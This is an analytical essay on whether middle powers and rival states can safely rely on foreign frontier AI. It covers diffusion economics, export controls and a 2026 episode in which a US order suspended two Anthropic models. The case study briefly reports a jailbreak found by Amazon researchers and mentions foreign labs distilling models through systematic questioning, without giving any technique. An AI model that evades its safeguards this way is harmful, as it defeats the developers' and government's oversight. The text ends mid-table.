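# Whether states can safely benefit from a rival's advanced AI without developing it

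## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Firms in the United States and China train nearly all of the leading general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Use is far more widespread, with over a billion people now talking to such systems every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Every other state has to choose how much AI to build for itself and how much to take from abroad, and the United States and China face a similar choice about each other's AI.

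One answer is that most states don't need to build advanced AI themselves. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, costs an enormous sum to create but comparatively little to use, and people in any country can use it. A state can therefore let others pay to build the model, then rent it, run it on its own machines, copy it, or buy what others make with it. The state gets the technology some months late, but has money left over for the hospitals, factories and armies that use AI. If several suppliers compete, and if a delay of months seldom matters, the state may benefit safely as well as cheaply.

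Späth (2026) makes this claim directly in *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis that the Austrian Institute for International Affairs produced in cooperation with the defence ministry. He divides what most people see as one race into two contests. The United States and China are competing for global primacy, so getting there first matters to them. All other states can obtain "strategically sufficient" AI without a domestic frontier model, because models that anyone may download have repeatedly caught up with the leaders within months. Späth calls this pattern a rubber band. He adds "for now", since the leading firms are trying to stop others from replicating their work. He also thinks reliance carries danger. He argues that no state outside the leading pair can secure every input to AI, so these states must choose among forms of "managed dependency".

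His argument exempts the two rivals, so there are two claims to distinguish. The modest claim is that a middle power (a state with real economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier developer) can get enough AI from abroad. The much bolder claim is that even a rival of the producer can do so and therefore need not race. Evidence for the modest claim does not support the bolder one without further argument.

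The claim also depends heavily on what counts as "enough." Researchers at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held a workshop on these questions in June 2026. Their memo, Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, highlights that many national strategies don't settle which uses need frontier AI and which need only "good enough" AI. The answer depends partly on how the technology develops. "Good enough" AI will suffice for most uses if downloadable models stay competitive, but for fewer if a handful of laboratories get far ahead. Even with competitive downloadable models, according to the memo, governments may still want the best models for a few special purposes.

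Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) dissent most sharply, in *Sovereign by necessity?*. They describe access to frontier AI as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw in days, even from allies. They point to June 2026, when a US order led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. They disagree with the optimists mainly about how dangerous reliance is. They too consider training at the leaders' pace out of reach for all but a handful of states, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) starts from the same premise. It recommends that middle powers specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a leading power, share capacity with other states, or hedge among suppliers, though none of these strategies ends dependence.

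The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks "sovereign AI" projects, which are publicly funded efforts to build up national computing power, models or data. Sixteen governments backed such projects in 2023, and by mid-2026 CNAS (2026) counted 67 countries and the European Union. This growth shows widespread unease about relying on foreign AI, but it doesn't show that all 67 countries are trying to build frontier models. Two in five of them back only a single project, and most projects concern data centres.

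### Models, weights and the routes between states

A current AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model.

Training sets a model's weights. The developer feeds the network vast amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

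Inference is the use of a model, after training, to answer a question or carry out a task. The claim that states need not build their own models depends on inference needing little computing, which is true for a single question. But newer models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents, which pursue a goal through many actions with little supervision, use far more computing than a chatbot does. Späth cites a forecast that inference, about a quarter of the demand for data-centre capacity in 2025, will overtake training by 2030. A state that had a model's weights but too few chips would be unable to use the model at the scale it wanted.

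Developers release models in two main ways. Under hosted access, users send requests over the internet to the supplier's computers and receive answers, but the weights stay on those computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and adjust. Open weights are less than full openness because, without the training data and methods, users can adapt the model but cannot reproduce it. Publishing the weights still shifts control from the developer to users. As the United Nations panel observes, the developer of an open-weight model cannot revoke access to it or see or stop its misuse.

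The AI frontier keeps moving, which makes it hard to sort countries by whether they have reached it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed threshold from Californian law, 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Outside estimates as of July 2026 put the French firm Mistral and the Canadian firm Cohere below it, so France and Canada count as middle powers although each has a company that trains general-purpose models. As computing gets cheaper, however, trailing developers will cross a fixed threshold without getting any closer to the lead. The capability lag matters more to a relying state, one that uses AI built elsewhere instead of building its own frontier models. This lag is the time between a frontier model reaching some level of ability and the state getting a model that can match it.

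A state can build its own AI without reaching the frontier. A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained a large model from scratch in about 73 days, with at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. This was a serious national project, carried out with a small fraction of the chips used to train a leading model.

Four routes can bring the benefit of a frontier model to a state that did not train it.

| Route | What reaches the relying state | Where the model runs |
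|---|---|---|
| Renting | Answers and completed tasks, over the internet | On the supplier's computers |
| Running published weights | The weights themselves | On computers the user chooses |
| Copying | A model with similar abilities, by distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or reverse engineering, or the original weights by theft | On the copier's computers |
| Buying goods or knowledge made with AI | Medicines, machines, software, scientific results | Wherever the maker runs it |

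The last route is easy to overlook because the buyer may never run a model. AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the predictions. A laboratory can look up a protein's predicted structure without running AlphaFold.

### Who builds

According to CNAS's index *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, last updated in August 2026, about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China, and companies from the two countries have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. The computing figure uses data from June 2025, and the model ranking dates from July 2026.

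The two countries contribute very unequally to the combined figure. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. These shares are based on where the machines are, though their owners may be in another country, and they exclude secret clusters. Notable AI models were spread a little more evenly, with US institutions producing 59 that year, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13.

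Private firms made 91 per cent of those models, so a "producer state" is a state whose firms train frontier models. The firms ordinarily decide who gets access, at what price and with which safeguards, so the government's power over foreign users depends on its power over the firms.

Producers rely on others too. One Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. No country, including the United States, controls every input. But unlike many relying states, a producer has something to withhold in return.

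### Ally, non-aligned state, adversary

What a relying state can expect depends heavily on its relationship with the producer. An ally has a defence commitment with the producer and usually shares intelligence and some export rules with it. A non-aligned state has no such tie and may deal with both producers at once. An adversary is a state the producer regards as a military or strategic threat, so the producer counts that state's gains as its own losses.

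These relations hold between pairs of states, so a country can have a different relation with each of the two producers. Japan is an ally of the United States and a rival of China, so a Japanese firm relies on an ally when it rents an American model and on a rival when it downloads a Chinese one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes a similar dilemma for users outside the United States, who can build either on American models that they might lose at any time or on domestic and open models (the open ones largely Chinese) that are a step behind and bring risks of their own. For an American ally, then, the models that nobody can switch off often come from the less friendly producer.

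Besides choosing which customers to serve, the producer may give them different capabilities. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts "capability tiering", in which different countries receive different versions of the same American system. An ally and a non-aligned state could then both hold contracts for nominally the same product but get different abilities from it.

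Relations between states sometimes change faster than a government can replace the software its ministries use, so a state that chooses a supplier is also betting on its relations with that supplier's government several years later.

### What "safely" can mean

People who disagree about whether reliance is safe often have different dangers in mind.

One danger is that the supply stops. A government may forbid the sale, the developer may retire the model or go out of business, or the price may rise beyond what the user can pay. Most of the political argument is about this danger. The Stanford memo reports that debates on AI sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies have focused mainly on dependency, market concentration and subordination to larger powers, and have given little attention to cross-border dangers such as cyberattacks or rogue AI agents.

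Another is that the product harms its user. A hosted model can expose confidential requests to the supplier, and any model may contain a hidden flaw planted on purpose. The harm can also be unintentional. Current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a government that deploys a foreign model in a local language may get a less safe product than the one the developer tested.

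The most serious danger is that the producer uses its lead against the relying state, through economic pressure, espionage or force. At the extreme, the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate all other states. A state that refused every foreign model would still face this danger, and with weaker tools, because the danger comes from the producer's lead and not from using its AI.

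A remedy for one danger may not remove the others. A state can keep using downloaded weights after the supplier turns hostile, but any hidden flaw in them remains. A hosted model can become unavailable overnight even if it has no flaws.

### Cutting off and watching

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the standard account of how a state gains power over other states through the services they depend on. It covers banking and the internet, and predates the current generation of AI.

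Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to become more lopsided. They were disputing the older, more hopeful view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the leading theorists of interdependence, who had expected that as countries became entangled, their dependence would be largely mutual and lopsided ties would even out over time. Networks become lopsided because newcomers join where most others already are, large providers get cheaper as they grow, and a member who leaves alone loses touch with everyone who stays. As a result, most traffic passes through a few hubs. Businesses create these hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover how they can use them.

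A state that controls a hub can limit or penalise others' use of it, which is called the "chokepoint effect". It can also collect information from what passes through the hub. This is called the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else.

To exercise either power, a state needs physical or legal authority over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies suited to using it. The second requirement explains why the two cases came out differently. SWIFT, a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels, carries payment instructions between banks. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The United States and its allies could both watch that traffic and cut others off from it, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could watch without anyone's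 consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be shut out. Farrell and Newman call their study, which covers only these two cases, a plausibility probe.

Hosted AI fits the theory closely. Requests from all over the world go to the data centres of a few firms, most of them American, and the government with authority over those firms can order them to stop serving someone. The legal gap that Farrell and Newman found for the internet is narrower here, because the US government can refuse access under export-control law, which lets a government require a licence before a technology goes to foreigners. How much it can monitor the requests is a separate legal and technical question.

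Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, because a buyer can go elsewhere. Published weights nearly fit this exception, because once a state has downloaded them, it can run the model without sending anything through the developer. But Nvidia alone supplies chips for 45 per cent of the sovereign infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, so a state that runs its models domestically may still depend on an American company for its next chips.

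## How much of the gain reaches states that did not build the technology

The economic case for relying on foreign AI begins with how little of the gain from an invention its inventor usually keeps. The economist William Nordhaus tried to measure that share in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a firm earns from a product or method its competitors lack. Nordhaus reasoned that if firms kept the gains from innovation, profits would rise with productivity, but if they couldn't, prices would fall along with costs and customers would get most of the benefit.

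He fitted a model of this process to US non-farm business from 1948 to 2001. Innovators captured about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and he judged that competition then reduced this share by about 20 per cent a year. Innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit over time, and nearly all the rest went to buyers.

Nordhaus's estimate is an average over half a century of American business, and it may not fit an industry with a few very large sellers. He also divided the gain between sellers and everyone else, not between countries. A hospital in Lisbon that pays the same price as one in Boston gets the same value for its money, provided the seller's government lets it buy.

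### What earlier technologies suggest

In *International Technology Diffusion*, Keller (2004) surveyed the research on how much technology crosses borders. In 1995 the seven largest industrial economies did about 84 per cent of the world's research and development. Keller concluded that in most countries foreign technology accounts for 90 per cent or more of productivity growth.

The figure relies heavily on a model by Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum. In their model, each country's researchers produce inventions of varying quality, which reach other countries after a delay. A country adopts an invention only if it is better than what the country already uses. Eaton and Kortum used the model to divide each country's productivity growth between home and foreign research. Home research accounted for about 60 per cent of growth in the United States, 35 per cent in Japan, and between 11 and 16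 per cent in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Keller, who gave less weight to research done far away, estimated a home share of about 10 per cent for nine smaller rich countries.

Another method gives a much smaller estimate of foreign research's role. David Coe and Elhanan Helpman compared countries' productivity with their own research and with that of the countries they imported from. Among the seven largest economies, a 1 per cent rise in domestic research was associated with a 0.23 per cent rise in productivity, against 0.06 per cent for foreign research. By this measure, foreign research contributes only 21 per cent of the combined gain in those economies, but about 60 per cent in smaller rich countries.

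The two results are far apart, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Coe and Helpman's ratio compares the effects of equal percentage increases in research, whereas Eaton and Kortum's figures are shares of the growth that took place. Keller also warns that the assumptions in models like Eaton and Kortum's may influence their results too much, and Keller's own figure for poor countries is extrapolated from rich ones. I trust the ranking more than the 90 per cent figure.

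By both methods' estimates, the smaller economies depend more on foreign technology, which supports the modest claim about middle powers much more than the bold one about the two leading rivals. The countries in these samples were also mostly American allies that traded freely with one another, so we can learn little from the results about how technology moves between adversaries.

Foreign technology also doesn't spread automatically. Keller estimated that its benefit halves with every 1,200 kilometres of distance, although distance mattered less by the early 1990s than it had in the late 1970s. He suggests that much know-how is tacit, meaning people can't fully write it down and have to pass it on in person. In one set of cases, even companies transferring technology to their own foreign branches spent an average of almost 20 per cent of project costs on the transfer. Education and domestic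 research also help countries absorb what others invent. Relative to the size of its economy, the Netherlands drew more of its productivity growth from domestic research than the United States did.

Some of these frictions may not apply to AI, because users can access a model over the internet and ask it for instructions. But a ministry still has to reorganise its records, train its staff and decide who is responsible for errors, and the supplier can do little of that from abroad.

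### Why adoption may matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding extends this reasoning from prosperity to power. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which keep improving for decades, are used in most industries and prompt further inventions. Ding argues that a country gains more later, as such a technology spreads through its whole economy, than by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits, which is the usual explanation for a country's rise. On this view, the country that benefits most is the one with enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to thousands of workplaces, even if the best inventors live elsewhere.

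Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. He credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American mechanical engineers carried from one industry to the next. A century later, Japan took large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and memory chips, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because computing spread more widely through the American economy, helped by a larger supply of trained software and computer engineers.

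This is only partly encouraging for a state that relies on a rival's AI. The winners in Ding's cases were strong inventors as well as strong adopters, so his cases include no great power that rented its central technology from a rival. Also, a factory that had bought a machine tool could keep using it without the maker's permission, whereas the provider of a hosted AI model can cut off access.

### Heavy users and builders

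The United States and China are not the heaviest users of AI by Microsoft's estimates, so adoption and invention do not always go together. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each economy who used a generative AI product, one that produces text, images or code, in a given quarter. The table takes its early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Its later figures come from two news reports, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026, in Chinese) and RYT9's September 2026 report on Microsoft's second-quarter figures (in Thai).

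| Economy | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Home to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% | No |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% | No |
| Norway | 48.6% | nearly 50% | No |
| France | 47.8% | nearly 50% | No |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% | No |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% | Yes |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% | No |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% | |
| China | 16.4% | no figure | Yes |

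The heaviest users are small, rich states that don't build frontier models, and the United States ranks 21st. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reached the same conclusion from earlier data and credited the leaders' early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use. Some heavy users, such as France and South Korea, train their own models, but most of their citizens don't use them.

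The figures have serious gaps. They come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot, and only partly cover Apple devices. The Star notes that consolidated data was lacking for China, so its 16.4 per cent is little better than a guess. The measure also counts users regardless of how much they use AI. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as an engineer who runs a team of agents all day, so American firms could be far ahead in intensive use without the ranking changing. The table is good evidence that people in states that did not build AI can get it, but weak evidence about how much their economies gain from it.

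AI adoption also bears out Keller's point that diffusion isn't automatic. At the end of 2025, 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the richer Global North used AI, against 14.1 per cent in the Global South. By mid-2026 the figures were 28.8 and 16.2 per cent. The gap widened from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, but the South's rate stayed at about 56 or 57 per cent of the North's. Not having built a frontier model doesn't explain the South's lower rate, since most of the North hasn't built one either.

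Producers can remove some obstacles for foreign users. Microsoft links rising AI use in Japan to models' improved command of languages other than English. Japanese users got this improvement without their country having to lead AI development.

### What waiting saves and what it costs

A relying state also benefits from falling prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye of the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard AI tests in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

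The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after AI first reaches that level, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge extra for a new ability only until competitors catch up. Nordhaus found a similar but much slower erosion of profits.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in prices, of 5- to 10-fold a year, which is still very fast. Benchmark questions are also easier to price than real work, where people have to check the results and redo some of them. AI companies have also been losing money, and Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the decline reflects investors subsidising users. If much of it does, prices could rise again when the investors stop.

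Waiting also reduces the gain. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of the best available AI doubles every year. A user who is *L* months behind then has AI worth 2^(−*L*/12) of the leader's, which is about 79 per cent at four months and 50 per cent at twelve. If value doubled every six months, the same delays would leave the user with 63 and 25 per cent.

If the follower's lag stays constant, its level remains the same percentage of the leader's, but the absolute gap keeps growing. Suppose the leader's level is 100 today and doubles every year, which puts a follower four months behind at 79. Three years later the leader is at 800 and the follower at 635. The follower is eight times as well off as before, but the gap has grown from 21 to 165.

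Whether that distance matters depends on the use. Once a model can read tax returns accurately, a tax office loses little by not having a better one, and the lag has meant four months of slower work. If prices fall at Epoch AI's average rate, the office would also pay less than half the original price after four months and about 8 per cent of it after a year. The leader's own tax office can buy the same cheap model, so the lower price gives the follower no edge. The follower instead saves money by not developing frontier models itself.

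Wide use can make up for a lag, as Ding's theory would predict. One rough way to compare countries is to multiply the share of people who use AI by the level of the AI they have. The United States, with 33 per cent of people using the best models, scores 33. The Emirates, with 73 per cent using models a year behind, scores about 37. This is a simplified calculation because it treats every user as equally productive, and the American economy is so much larger that its total gain would far exceed the Emirates' anyway. But the calculation suggests that a government with low adoption might gain more from raising adoption than from shortening its lag by a few months.

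### Richer, with less bargaining power

A state that relies on another's AI may gain from it but gain less than the producer does. Scholars of international relations have long disputed whether states should care more about how much they gain or about how their gains compare with others'. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states should care more about the comparison, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy and could use its larger gains against them. Robert Powell replied in 1991 that this worry matters mainly when a state would lose little enough by fighting to turn its advantage into a threat. On Powell's view, the producer's adversary has much more reason than its ally to fear a widening gap.

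Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, thinks in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) that even allies should worry. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI keeps advancing, that American developers reap most of the gains, and that the best AI comes to dominate both the economy and statecraft. Other countries would still grow richer under these assumptions, but their exports would buy a shrinking share of a fast-growing world economy, and customers in the leading countries would decide which new products were worth making. Countries without frontier developers would have less and less to offer or withhold, and eventually little influence.

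If two economies start at equal size and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 10, after ten years the slower one will be 34 per cent larger than it was, but only about half the size of the other. Its citizens may be content with that gain, but it will have less leverage in trade negotiations.

A constant lag isn't enough to justify Leicht's word "permanent". If a follower stays four months behind, it keeps 79 per cent of the leader's level indefinitely. Its share shrinks only if the lag lengthens, or if the leader gets more growth from AI of the same quality. Leicht expects the lag to lengthen, because leaders can spend their revenue on more computing power and use capable models to build better ones, while followers can't raise enough capital to keep pace. He also thinks Chinese firms are becoming less willing to release their models openly. The evidence up to 2025 looked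 better for followers. Epoch AI reported in *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

His other argument doesn't require the lag to grow. In cyberattack and defence, financial trading and some kinds of business competition, one side's AI works directly against the other's. What a state needs then depends on what its opponent has, so there may be no level that is "good enough". A lag of four months could cost a trading firm most of its profits, even though its model is 79 per cent as good.

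The usual reply is that most work doesn't need the best AI. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, argues that much useful work needs only an adequate model, run many thousands of times, for instance to read every paper on a topic. That is plausible, though the post doesn't measure how much work fits this description. Leicht himself, in *Import Imperatives* (2026), grants that some uses may not need the very best AI, but argues that firms with inferior tools may lose customers to foreign rivals, and that governments may be overwhelmed by legal challenges and regulatory filings that other people's AI has written.

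The disagreement is therefore about how much of AI's value depends on competition, where someone else's better model makes one's own worth less. Such competition hardly affects a tax office but shapes nearly all of a currency trader's work. A machinery exporter falls somewhere in between, depending on how far AI can cut its competitors' costs. Neither Leicht nor CatalystNeuro estimates how much of AI's value is competitive, and without that estimate nobody can say whether a lag of several months would be a minor inconvenience or cause severe harm over time.

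Even if Leicht is right, that doesn't mean a middle power should build its own frontier models. He thinks the attempt would probably fail and make matters worse. A government that has paid for a national champion will be tempted to push domestic firms to use the champion's models. Firms with weaker tools then lose export markets and ask for protection too, and the protected part of the economy grows. Keller describes a similar problem in India, which aimed at relatively advanced products during its decades of import substitution, but whose products fell short of international quality standards. South Korea and Hong Kong began with simpler goods, kept dealing with foreign firms and customers, and gradually moved to more advanced products.

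Leicht recommends that middle powers import the best AI, spread it quickly through their economies, and keep something that the producer needs in return. This strategy works better for the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines, than for a state with nothing scarce to sell. It works worst for an adversary. China has leverage over the United States through its rare earth metals, but Washington would be very reluctant to trade a frontier model for them.

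## Using models hosted in a rival state, and how access is cut off or rationed

Most states can import the best AI only by renting it, because the leading American developers don't publish the weights of their strongest models. A customer opens an account, accepts the supplier's terms and pays for the amount of text the model reads and writes. Software at the supplier's data centre checks the account and screens each request for dangerous content before the model answers. The customer needs no special chips and can use a new model on the day it comes out. But several parties can refuse a request, and the customer can do little about it.

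### Who can stop a request

Suppliers can refuse to serve whole countries, and American ones have used their terms of service to shut out Chinese customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a list of the places it serves. China is not on it, but the United Arab Emirates is, according to the technology site tbreak. OpenAI began blocking requests from China to its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operate. The rule therefore excludes a Singapore company that is majority-owned by a Chinese firm, even though Singaporean-owned companies there can buy access.

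A supplier can enforce such terms only against customers it can identify. It sees a payment card, an email address and the apparent location of an internet connection, but users can route their connection through another country, and a company may not disclose its owners. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek extracted its models' abilities by questioning them systematically. People in China can therefore still reach American models, but a Chinese ministry or bank can't depend on them, because the supplier may close the account as soon as it learns who is behind it.

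Suppliers can also refuse individual requests. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for attempts to use a model for purposes such as hacking. In mid-2026, when the classifiers blocked a request to Fable 5, the company's best public model, the request went to an older, weaker model instead.

Many businesses rent a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose cloud services have their own contracts and rules about whom they serve. A cloud company can cut off a customer the developer would accept, and can sometimes serve one the developer would refuse. After OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible businesses there could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud.

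The producer state's law overrides all these private decisions. The United States had applied export controls to AI almost entirely by restricting chips, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, until it applied them to a model in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that a new model, Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for public release. It gave the model to a small group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June the company released a model with similar abilities in two forms. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which had fewer. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than anything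 it had previously made generally available.

An executive order of 2 June had just invited developers to let federal agencies examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the law firm HSF Kramer points out that the order expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. Anthropic gave the US government an early look at Fable 5. Company staff and testers from the US government, the British government and private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards.

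On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

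The order covered a Canadian on a work visa in Ohio but not an American living in Toronto, so Anthropic couldn't comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Within hours, it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

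The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied some of its computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He likened the danger to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor software flaws, which weaker models could also find. One of those models, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so if Anthropic was right, the order withheld little from China.

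The two sides then settled in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and federal agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after they lost access, though customers of the three big cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect them.

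When users regained access, the product included a new classifier that Anthropic had trained. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

Anthropic made other concessions. Officials dropped the licence requirement after the company accepted several security conditions, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give government agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, warn them promptly of serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises extended older arrangements.

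### Whether answering a foreigner is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The department normally publishes a new control and invites comments, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence. It had already used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore treats the letter to Anthropic as a familiar tool with unprecedented breadth, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

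The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The Harvard essay describes this as odd, because the order also shut out users in every allied country and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

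The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If an engineer in Texas hands controlled blueprints to a Brazilian colleague, the law can treat this as an export to Brazil. But the rule requires a "release" of technology, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is one. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control.

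It might have meant the weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling their export would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to repair the flaw.

The letter might have been meant to cover dangerous answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattack, so an answer containing a working attack might count as technology. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named two models but no type of answer and no controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

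Or it might have meant any use of the running model, the reading with the weakest legal case. Users of Fable 5 see the model's answers but not its weights, design or code, and in 2016 the department explained that merely having potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

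The government's best reply is that if a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers, a technique called distillation, then selling those answers gradually transfers the model. The Harvard essay counters with the older case of object code, the runnable form of software that a computer produces from programmers' readable source code. Skilled people can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes object code. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make object code a release, it shouldn't make a model's answers one either. This argument weakens as distillation gets easier.

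In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that its Canadian teams had lost a tool they needed. The government lifted the order a week later. The models were offline for 19 days even though the law was unclear, because Anthropic obeyed at once and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the negotiations.

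The Biden administration's AI diffusion framework of January 2025 limited exports of advanced chips country by country and, for the first time, put the weights of the most powerful unpublished models on the export control list. It favoured 18 close allies and partners and barred nearly all exports to China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes. All other countries, including some NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, were in a middle group. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, saying it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements.

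A state that relied on a rival's models would have had reasons to prefer the framework to the letter. It would have known in advance which group it belonged to, and because the framework's control on models applied to their weights, ordinary foreign customers could have kept using hosted models. Rescinding the framework also removed the category under which officials could have listed a model openly, which may help explain why they resorted to a private letter.

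In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis examines whether the government could have cut off Americans' access to the models as well. He considers emergency economic powers, the Defense Production Act and other laws, and finds no clear and immediately usable way to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Export law worked immediately, but it applied to foreigners. Similarly, in the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but let its own citizens use it freely. Christakis concludes that the distinction by nationality probably came from the statute and wasn't the purpose of the order. He may well be right, but foreign customers will still be the people the government can cut off fastest in the next emergency.

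### Access by list

Suppliers and the US government have rarely cut off access entirely. More often, they have rationed the strongest models by deciding who may use them and when. The table covers Anthropic's most capable models through 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | A few dozen organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations, including new ones in more than 15 countries |
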